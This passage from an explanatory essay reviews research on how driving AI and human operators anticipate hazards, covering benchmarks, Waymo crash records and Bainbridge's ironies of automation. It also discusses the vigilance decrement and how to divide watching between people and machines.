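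The system was best at detecting low visibility, which affects the whole picture. It did poorly on road debris, possibly because CLIP shrinks each picture and loses small details. It also judged each frame alone, so it could not tell a flashing light from a steady one. Small changes in wording greatly affected its results. When the researchers replaced "road work ahead" with "construction zone" and changed the matching description of a normal road, the combined accuracy score for construction sites fell from 0.56 to 0.31.

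COOOL's annotators also recorded how the driver in each video reacted. These records could be used to build a human baseline, but Greer and colleagues did not use them to compare the software with drivers. The 2025 successor, 2COOOL, combines COOOL with two other collections for a total of about 700 videos, including some without any incident. Entrants' software has to estimate the time until a hazard or accident, identify what is involved and write a short report. AlShami and colleagues described the contest before it took place, so their paper contains no scores.

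### Why unusual does not mean dangerous

Low confidence scores, high energy scores and large feature distances all indicate that something differs from the training data. But most unusual things on a road are harmless, such as a carnival float, a car wrapped in advertising or a person in a costume waiting to cross. Many dangers look ordinary, such as a child standing beside a parked van or the car ahead braking.

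Suppose a car meets something unusual but harmless every 10 miles and something unusual and dangerous every 10,000 miles. A detector that flagged everything unusual and nothing familiar would flag about 1,000 harmless things for each dangerous one. Unnecessary braking is risky because the car behind may not stop in time. The detector would still be useful if its alarm led only to a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator while the software gathers more evidence.

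Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* that the same cue can have several explanations. A car may brake for an obstacle that the driver behind cannot see yet, for a traffic light, or because traffic is slowing normally. The driver behind has to work out which explanation fits the scene, just as a nurse has to work out why a baby's temperature is falling.

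### Predicting a hazard that is still out of sight

Liu and colleagues built PotentialRiskQA to test this kind of inference. They collected 523 driving videos in which an early cue appears before the hazard becomes visible, and experts marked both moments. The median gap between them was 1.63 seconds. The cue typically came 2.9 seconds before the collision or near-collision, and the hazard became visible 1.5 seconds before it.

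Seven small vision-language models received five frames from the two seconds before the hazard appeared. They had to describe the scene, identify the cue, predict the hazard and recommend an action. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1 against the reference answers. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the seven models:

| What the grader assessed | Before training | After training |
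|---|---|---|
| Predicting the right hazard | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| Avoiding unsupported hazards | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Recommending a suitable action | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Training improved the recommended actions far more than the predictions behind them. In one example, an untrained model found nothing unusual on a motorway and recommended keeping speed. After training, it treated the brake lights of the car ahead as a sign of a hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down. But every video in the collection leads to a hazard, so a model can do well by learning to recommend caution. The test can't measure the false alarm rate without harmless videos, such as one of a car braking for a red light. The very low scores for avoiding unsupported hazards suggest that this rate would be high.

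Speed is another obstacle. One of the models took 1.49 seconds to produce the full answer, and a larger one took 2.35 seconds. The first would use up nearly all of the typical 1.63-second advantage, and the second would finish after the hazard had come into view.

Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, tested a similar ability in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, buses and pedestrians share the road with few lane markings. They labelled 500 images by type of hazard, severity, timing and the right defensive action. In 404 images the danger was latent, meaning that it could develop but was not yet immediate, as when a bus hides part of the road. Three small models did worse than simple guessing rules on several questions:

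| Question | Range for the three models | Same answer for every image |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | 88.0% to 89.2% correct | 89.0%, answering "yes" |
| What kind of hazard is it? | 27.6% to 38.2% correct | 41.0%, answering "rickshaw or easybike" |
| Is the danger immediate or latent? | 1.6% to 12.4% correct | 80.8%, answering "latent" |

The model with the best overall score for severity missed all 58 of the most serious cases. The results for timing are harder to interpret, because a still image does not show how fast anything is moving. Four students each labelled a quarter of the images and two of them reviewed all the labels, but nobody measured how often independent labellers would agree. One model answered "both" for 283 images, which may reflect a different understanding of the words as well as poor foresight.

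Neither benchmark includes answers from human drivers, so the scores do not show how far the models fall short of people. The models are also small, and none of them drives a car.

People did take part in a study of a more basic skill, knowing where to look. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to mark the places they would examine in 4,887 everyday scenes, either to find a given object or to remember the scene. Researchers had already recorded the eye movements of human observers, ten for each task, on the same images. When the object was absent, the models' search maps had an average correlation of 0.45 and 0.40 with those of people searching for it, but only 0.19 and 0.22 with those of people looking freely. Neither model had trained on eye movements, so they seem to have learned from pictures and text where an object such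 as a bottle is likely to be.

That kind of knowledge would help software watch the gap between parked cars before a child appears. But the scenes did not test driving hazards, and during a search the models barely matched the order in which people looked. Order matters on a road because a driver who looks at the right place two seconds late may gain nothing from it. As in the Danish ferry study, the direction of someone's gaze is also weak evidence of what they have understood.

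### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

A driving model that recognises a hazard still has to change the car's path. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six research models on this. Four were vision-language-action models, which extend a vision-language model to plan a path as well. The other two were world-action models, which build on software that generates video and so has learned how scenes tend to develop.

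The researchers took 4,273 real driving scenes and inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into the path the car had driven. The car would reach the object in 0.5 to 2 seconds. Only the object and its shadow differed between the original and edited scenes, so any change in the planned path was a response to the object. The inserted objects were easy to see, since an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera pictures.

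Four of the models hardly reacted to the object, whose presence never increased their share of safe plans by more than six percentage points. The two Alpamayo models did better. When a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's share of safe plans rose by 36 points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

Both Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. With a pedestrian in the way, the written reasoning usually included slowing down or stopping, but the planned path mostly did not slow enough. The reasoning does have some influence, because the plans became less safe when the researchers replaced it with reasoning from the original scene. Greer and colleagues also found that a description of the scene does not automatically help software steer. When they fed CLIP's general description of a scene into a path planner, the planner's average error over three seconds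 rose from 1.42 to 2.01.

Ordinary training may weaken emergency reactions. Over three stages of training, one model's score for normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its gain in safe plans for a stationary car at low speeds fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. Emergencies are rare in normal driving data, so a model can improve its average score while getting worse at handling them.

The researchers briefly trained that model further on edited scenes paired with paths in which the vehicle braked in time, mixed with ordinary scenes and scenes with the same objects off to one side. They adjusted only the part that produces the path. The average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. For standing animals, which had not appeared in the extra training, it rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. The score for normal driving barely changed (86.2 before and 86.0 after).

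The result with animals is encouraging because it suggests that developers do not have to anticipate every object. A model can learn to brake for a blocked path and apply that response to something new. But an animal resembles other obstacles more than smoke or a sagging power cable does. In a further test on real pictures, in which the researchers changed only the car's stated speed, the retrained model planned safely in 54% of cases, up from 7% originally but still much too low for a car.

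ReactBench-AD has no human baseline either, and in some of its scenes no driver could avoid a collision. At 30 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react would hit an object one second ahead before starting to brake. With two seconds' warning, the same driver could stop with about 4 m to spare. The test also examines only a single plan, whereas a car on the road replans continually and might react a moment later.

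### What the crash records of driverless taxis show

Waymo's deployed driverless taxis have more sensors than these research models and have been tested far more. They also provide the strongest evidence that a machine can be safe without a skilled driver's foresight.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to Human Progress's summary of the results, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

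The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

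Waymo's own figures now cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
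| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. The smallest reduction was for rear-end crashes, which makes sense if other drivers often hit the taxis from behind. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports a much larger reduction from the IIHS study, 91% fewer rear-end collisions, but that study covered different years and counted different crashes.

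To make its comparison fairer, Waymo left motorways out of its benchmark, allowed for injury crashes that people do not report and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The company chose these methods itself, but the IIHS study also found that Waymo's taxis crashed less often than human drivers. Chance cannot explain the difference in that study either. Waymo had 64 crashes, and at the human rate it would have had about 203.

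The benchmark, though, is the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, rather than the skilled, attentive operator with whom this comparison began. If skilled, attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average, the 68% advantage in the IIHS study would shrink to 36%. That would still favour the machine, but nobody has measured the crash rate of comparable experienced, sober and attentive drivers on the same streets. The figures also apply only to cars that drive themselves completely, not to those whose drivers must supervise the automation.

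### How attention can outweigh foresight

The timings in PotentialRiskQA help explain how a car with weaker foresight could crash less. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s², so that it needs about 12 m to stop. A person takes one second to react and a machine 0.3 seconds, which are assumed values:

| Who is driving | Time from first noticing to impact | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
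|---|---|---|---|
| Person who reads the early cue | 2.9 s | 26 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| Person who waits to see the obstacle | 1.5 s | 7 m | Hits it at 33 km/h |
| Machine that waits to see the obstacle | 1.5 s | 17 m | Stops with 5 m to spare |
| Machine, obstacle hidden for longer | 1.0 s | 10 m | Hits it at 22 km/h |

The person who reads the cue has the widest margin. In the typical case, the machine also avoids the crash, without foresight, because it reacts quickly. It reacts quickly every time, while a person reads the cue only when looking at the right place. If a driver missed one cue in ten, the machine would do better in this situation even though the driver understands the road better. Foresight is needed in the last row, where the obstacle appears too late for a fast reaction alone to prevent a crash.

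The crash data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Single-vehicle crashes fell the most, and they often result from speed, alcohol or inattention. Driving slowly near hidden spaces and accurately predicting what other road users will do would also reduce crashes. Waymo's cars may have more foresight than the research models, but crash counts cannot separate the effect of foresight from the effects of attention, caution and reaction speed.

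### Stopped school buses

Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo taxis driving past buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be about to cross. The school district had counted about 20 such incidents by early December, some after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation, and Waymo issued a software recall.

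School buses are common and familiar, and their lights and stop arms are designed to attract attention. The failure was therefore more likely in interpreting the scene or choosing a response than in sensing it. Even a new driver knows that a child may come round the front of the bus. The taxis' quick reactions would offer some protection if one did, but the law requires drivers to stop so that a child's safety does not depend on a last-moment reaction.

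Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and a fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. But a software error can affect many more cars than one driver's misunderstanding, because every taxi running the same software can repeat the mistake until engineers correct it.

### Building a human benchmark for a single conflict

To judge whether a good driver would have avoided a particular collision, researchers need a model of how people respond that they can place in the same situation as the machine. Average crash rates cannot settle the question. Schumann, Engström and colleagues, some of whom work at Waymo, published such a model in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

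Their model uses active inference, a theory in which people constantly predict what will happen and act to keep events close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver expects the car ahead to keep moving and prefers to make progress without a collision. When the car ahead brakes, what the driver sees departs from the prediction. The driver switches to braking or steering once enough evidence has built up that the current plan will not work. The driver chooses the new plan based on how well its likely results match the driver's preferences and how much it would reduce uncertainty.

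The researchers checked the model against human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. The model reproduced findings from earlier studies and a driving simulator, including when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose. Engineers can run such a model many times in a reconstructed conflict to estimate how often people would crash and at what speed. They can then put the automated system through the same conflict.

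This gives a fairer standard than the average crash rate because engineers can specify an attentive driver and give the person and the machine the same amount of time. The benchmark's quality depends on the human data behind it, and a simulator study cannot capture everything an experienced driver knows about a familiar street. Both situations also involve ordinary vehicles doing something drivers have learned to fear. To build a benchmark for a kangaroo or a cloud of smoke, researchers would need to measure how people respond to those, and they could start with the driver reactions in COOOL's videos.

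## What happens to a skilled person who is kept in the loop

The attentive driver in a benchmark model is driving the car, but in many automated systems the skilled person watches the machine do the work and takes over if it fails. This is one form of human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person takes part in, or can override, what an automated system does. Most of the evidence on how experienced operators notice early cues comes from people who were doing the work themselves, so it may not hold for people who only watch.

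### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the difficulty with examples mainly from industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it cannot cope. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they have to take unusual actions and need more skill than they would for normal running. But because normal running is now automated, they no longer get the practice that kept up their skill.

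Manual skill fades without use. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. An operator who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether it is behaving oddly because of a fault or because of their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

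The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It consists of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house had such a picture because he had been fighting the fire and knew what to expect. Someone who arrived just then would have felt the heat but not known that the fire was responding strangely.

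Automation can hide early signs of danger. Suppose a controller keeps a leaking tank at the right level by gradually opening the inlet valve. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to manage. An operator working the valve by hand would probably have noticed that it had to be opened further and further. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes and make their own failures obvious.

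She also doubted that a person could check an automatic system's decisions as it makes them. If the computer uses more information than a person can and works faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the designers may have installed the computer because they considered human judgement inadequate for the task.

Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and general research on memory and attention. She did not measure how quickly the ability to notice trouble declines. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that supports part of her case. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automatic control. This shows that monitoring has an immediate effect on detection, but not that it causes a lasting loss of skill. Whether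 drivers lose skill over the longer term is still an open question. Researchers at UMass Amherst have a project running through 2026 on how driver assistance changes the way people anticipate hazards.

### How attention declines during a watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators should work before a break. Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer that moved in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report an occasional double step.

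*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. (This is Raymond Klein, not the Klein who studied fire officers.) Mackworth found that people detected fewer targets after the first half hour, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive made no difference.

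Bainbridge concluded that nobody can effectively watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. This claim is stronger than the experimental evidence, which shows that performance declines but does not collapse. In one later study, interruptions of just 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Real watches are also harder because dangers are so rare. Some classic experiments had about 30 targets an hour, whereas a train driver may complete a whole shift without meeting an obstacle. In an experiment where targets made up between 2% and 36% of displays, people had lower hit rates and lower false alarm rates when targets were rarer. Someone who expects nothing to happen seems to need more evidence before reporting anything.

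Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. By the late 1970s, most experiments suggested that people came to need stronger evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion), while their ability to tell signals from noise (discriminability, or d′) often stayed the same. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that discriminability usually fell too, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

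Recent work has reopened the question by adding brief lapses of attention as another explanation. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, found that lapses and stricter criteria for reporting a signal accounted for most of the decline. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, examines the same two causes. But the experiment in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* found both lower sensitivity (d′) and a stricter criterion.

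Lapses are hard to distinguish from the other causes. Suppose a lookout with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% stops paying attention for a quarter of the watch. The hit rate falls to 60% and the false alarm rate to 3.75%. The standard formulas give a d′ of 2.03 instead of 2.49, and a criterion of +0.76 instead of +0.40. The lookout appears less perceptive and more reluctant to report, although their perception and willingness to report are unchanged while they are paying attention. The cause matters because a clearer display may help someone whose perception has declined but not someone who is daydreaming.

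### Drivers who supervise a car

Many new cars can steer and control their speed for long periods, but the driver remains fully responsible. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* distinguishes this arrangement from self-driving. The driver therefore has to watch the road as carefully as before, with much less to do.

George Nasser, Ben Morrison and their colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia tested how supervising an automated car affects hazard recognition (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated or ordinary mode. Those supervising the automation rated their own situation awareness more highly than those driving themselves. But they travelled farther before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with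 its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

At 50 km/h, six kilometres takes about seven minutes, so these drivers fell behind much sooner than the half-hour mark in Mackworth's experiments. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a study of brain responses, offers a possible explanation. It found a drop in attention early in automated driving, which the researchers attribute to low demand, and a separate decline after prolonged driving with or without automation. Short shifts would help only with the later decline.

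Downes reports the direction of the differences at Macquarie but not their size. A slow reaction also doesn't always mean the driver noticed the hazard late, because a supervising driver may see it and wait to see whether the car responds. The false confidence is worrying in either case, because drivers who believe they are alert have no reason to put down a phone or take a break.

*Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) reports a more severe test, in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 133 m in the additional 4.8 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted out of its lane. Keeping a small part of the physical task may therefore help, although the experiment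 measured how drivers steered after a failure, not whether they noticed an unfamiliar hazard.

Drivers who have looked away need time to understand the scene as well as to take the wheel. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which this took about seven seconds. In the driving videos that Liu and colleagues collected, the early cue typically appeared 2.9 seconds before the collision or near-collision, so a distracted supervisor would still be working out what was on the road when it happened.

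Supervision can also make people sleepy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports that supervisors felt sleepier than people driving manually and showed more of the slow eye movements that accompany drowsiness. After the drive, they had slower reactions and more lapses on a separate test. Music reduced many of these effects, but not all. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe the general problem as too little mental demand. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies of drivers' workload gave mixed results.

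### When more automation is easier on the person

The closest railway equivalent to the supervising driver is the driver of a GoA2 train, who watches the track while the system controls the speed. Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center studied staff at different grades of automation. In *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, an article for the EU's railway agency, he reports that staff had a better-balanced workload and less fatigue at GoA3 and GoA4 than at GoA2. They also performed better in some respects, such as reacting faster to a braking instruction on a display.

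This makes sense because staff at the higher grades worked remotely and intervened when the automation reached its limits, instead of sitting in the cab waiting for something to happen. The result doesn't show that removing the driver makes a train better at noticing danger. Reacting to a braking instruction is much easier than spotting a person beside the track, and the automation has to detect its own limits before anyone can help. Brandenburger's published diagram also gives only the direction and rough strength of the effects, with no performance result for GoA3.

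Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) raise similar concerns about GoA2 in the newest European assessment, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*. They analysed drivers' tasks on Sweden's Iron Ore Line and concluded that a move to GoA2 would expose drivers to boredom, fatigue, too little work and loss of skill. They based this forecast on the tasks and earlier research, and did not follow drivers through the change.

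They also simulated a Dutch line with drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers working together. Giving the driver less to do increased the controllers' workload, because the information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing software and procedures. Passenger acceptance is an obstacle for a railway that wants to skip GoA2 and remove staff altogether. In a survey of 519 European passengers, acceptance was strong for GoA2 and GoA3 but much lower for GoA4, partly because people worried about having no staff on board.

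### What a remote operator no longer feels

Remote operation keeps a person available without putting one on every train. But train drivers detect some faults by sound, vibration and smell, and a camera transmits none of these.

*Remote train driving from the driver's perspective* (2025) describes an experiment in which 15 licensed Swedish drivers drove a small prototype train along 700 m of track, once from on board and once from a control station. The speed limit was 25 km/h. The drivers said speed, braking distance and track condition were harder to judge from the control station. They missed the vibration and engine noise, and some missed depth perception and side vision. Most preferred the cab, though several would accept remote driving on secured routes.

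The video delay probably wasn't the main cause, because it was under 150 milliseconds, and a train at 25 km/h travels only about 1 m in that time. The drivers asked for several camera angles, and for sounds or vibrations to replace what they normally feel. A microphone and an accelerometer could supply some of these cues if the designers know which sensations matter.

These were first impressions of an unfamiliar train, and the researchers did not test how many hazards or faults the drivers detected. The same research group had earlier found that drivers were more cautious when driving remotely and considered it more demanding and frustrating. Drivers who spent months at a control station might adapt, but they might also become less aware of what they were missing, especially if they had never worked in a cab.

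Operators of uncrewed ships face a similar change. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that they lose the physical cues available on board and depend more on their technology, while their job becomes mainly supervision. They therefore have less information in a job where people's attention tends to fade.

### The arithmetic of two watchers

Two watchers can do better than either one alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine each have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. Both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangers. If either can raise the alarm, they catch the other 96%, but they also give false alarms in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless scenes. If both have to agree, they catch only 0.8² = 64% of dangers, but false alarms fall to 0.05² = 0.25% of harmless scenes.

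Real watchers' errors are rarely independent, because some dangers are hard for anyone to see. If m is the miss rate of each watcher and r is the correlation between their misses,

share of dangers that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The same formula works for false alarms, with the false alarm rate in place of m. The table assumes the same correlation for both kinds of error:

| Rule | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) | Identical errors (r = 1) |
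|---|---|---|---|
| Either may raise the alarm | 96% hits, 9.75% false alarms | 88% hits, 7.4% false alarms | 80% hits, 5% false alarms |
| Both must agree | 64% hits, 0.25% false alarms | 72% hits, 2.6% false alarms | 80% hits, 5% false alarms |

If both watchers make identical errors, the second adds nothing. The pair can do worse than one watcher if they miss the same dangers but raise different false alarms. The "either" rule then still catches only 80% of dangers, but its false alarm rate rises to 9.75% and d′ falls from 2.49 to 2.14.

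Independent errors are valuable because they let two watchers catch more dangers with fewer added false alarms than lowering the alarm threshold would produce. In 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are dangerous, two independent watchers under the "either" rule catch 16 more dangers than one watcher and raise about 470 more false alarms, or about 29 for each additional danger. A single watcher who accepted weaker evidence to go from catching 80% of dangers to 95% would raise 99 more false alarms for each additional danger.

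The best rule depends on what an alarm sets off. The "either" rule suits a hospital ward where an alarm sends a nurse to take another look. An express train's emergency brake needs something closer to agreement, unless waiting for the second opinion uses up the time left to act.

In many workplaces the machine raises an alarm and the person then checks it. This works like the agreement rule, because the person can dismiss false alarms but can't recover a danger that the machine missed. The pair's hit rate therefore cannot exceed the machine's 80%. To catch what the machine misses, the person has to keep watching independently, which long supervision makes difficult. If relying on the machine reduced the person's own hit rate from 80% to 20%, the "either" rule would catch 84% of dangers instead of 96%, even if the person's errors were independent of the machine's.

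Designers can make the operator's and the machine's errors more independent by giving each different evidence. A driver's eyes and a colour camera both fail in fog, while radar keeps working. A nurse can see mottled skin, and a heart-rate monitor can measure the time between heartbeats. But the warnings from CONCERN, the hospital software, depend on what nurses have already noticed.

People may also wrongly treat a machine's predictions as independent of their own judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent. A person and a machine looking at the same blurred scan can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

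### Experiments on people working with AI

People rarely follow a fixed rule for combining their judgement with a machine's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

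People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment shows both patterns, with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
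|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for that judgment. If this is right, an experienced nurse could gain more than a novice from a machine that also watches the patient, while a supervisor whose skill has faded might overrule the machine at the wrong times.

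In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger analysis of generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each step, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

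In the larger analysis, dividing a task between people and AI was clearly associated with better results, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. For a lookout, this could mean that the machine searches for small shapes while the person works out what other ships intend to do.

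These results do not transfer directly to operators who watch for rare dangers. In most experiments in the 2024 analysis, people chose from a fixed set of answers. Few such tasks resemble watching for hours while nothing happens, and an unfamiliar hazard may not fit any of the given answers. Neither analysis shows how working with AI affects people's skills over the years.

Operators can also ignore a detection aid or switch it off. In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, Facino, Vladescu and Lutteroth describe distrust as a major obstacle to using AI alongside sonar operators, who have to pick out real targets from confusing echoes. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters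 to the people who have it. Running the plant by hand also kept those operators in practice.

### Five ways to divide the work

Designers can divide the noticing between people and machines in several ways, and each affects how newcomers become experts:

| Design | What it demands of the person | Where newcomers would gain experience |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Nothing during operation, but engineers have to understand failures afterwards | Simulators, test sites, incident records and any services that still have operators |
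| Passive supervision | Long periods of attention with little to do, then a rapid takeover | Scheduled manual work and simulators |
| Active operator with a machine as second watcher | The whole job, plus judging the machine's alerts | Daily work |
| Remote backup | Quickly understanding a problem from screens | Time on board before moving to the control room, then real calls and simulators |
| Software that learns from experts' behaviour | The whole job, in a way that leaves a usable record | Daily work, if employers keep enough experts to teach them |

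Replacing the operator entirely avoids both fading attention and slow takeovers, and Waymo's crash record shows that it can work on city streets. It is easier to justify where the machine can stop safely when it is uncertain, as a car often can. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she argued that only a reliable automatic response is adequate, and that nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The machine must still detect that something is wrong. After a generation, the people investigating its failures may never have done the job, and may not know what an experienced operator would have noticed.

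Passive supervision relies on people for something they do badly, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. It may also seem to work better at first than it will later. In 1983, Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on simulators where this was impractical. Simulators can present rare faults that are unfamiliar to the trainee, but not faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need general strategies for working out what is wrong. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they have the fewest chances to practise on the job.

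An operator who stays active keeps in practice and keeps track of what is happening. The best example is the trial of the heart-rate monitor for premature babies, in which nurses and doctors went on examining the babies and fewer died when staff could see the score. This design saves little labour, and the operator still gets tired. A poor aid can also make things worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which people made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

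Newcomers could come to depend on the machine. A new nurse who waits for the warning score to rise may never learn to connect mottled skin with a falling temperature. A hospital could ask trainees to record their own assessment before they see the score, which would give them feedback on their judgement and keep it independent of the machine.

Remote backup may give people more practice with difficult cases than passive supervision does. Suppose a train needs help once every 2,000 hours. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year would deal with a problem less than once a year when supervising one train, but about 16 times a year when covering 20. However, remote operators would see mostly trouble and little of the normal running they need to compare it with, and two trains might need help at once. Time on board would teach newcomers how a normal train sounds and feels, as long as the railway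 still runs some trains with drivers. Remote backup also offers little protection against an unfamiliar hazard that the machine fails to detect, because the machine won't call the operator.

Software such as CONCERN learns from experts' behaviour, so it does not have to ask them to explain what they noticed. But it depends on nurses continuing to visit patients, make their own decisions and record what they do. If a hospital used the software as a reason to employ fewer experienced nurses, it would lose some of the behaviour the software learns from and some of the people who teach new nurses what to look for.
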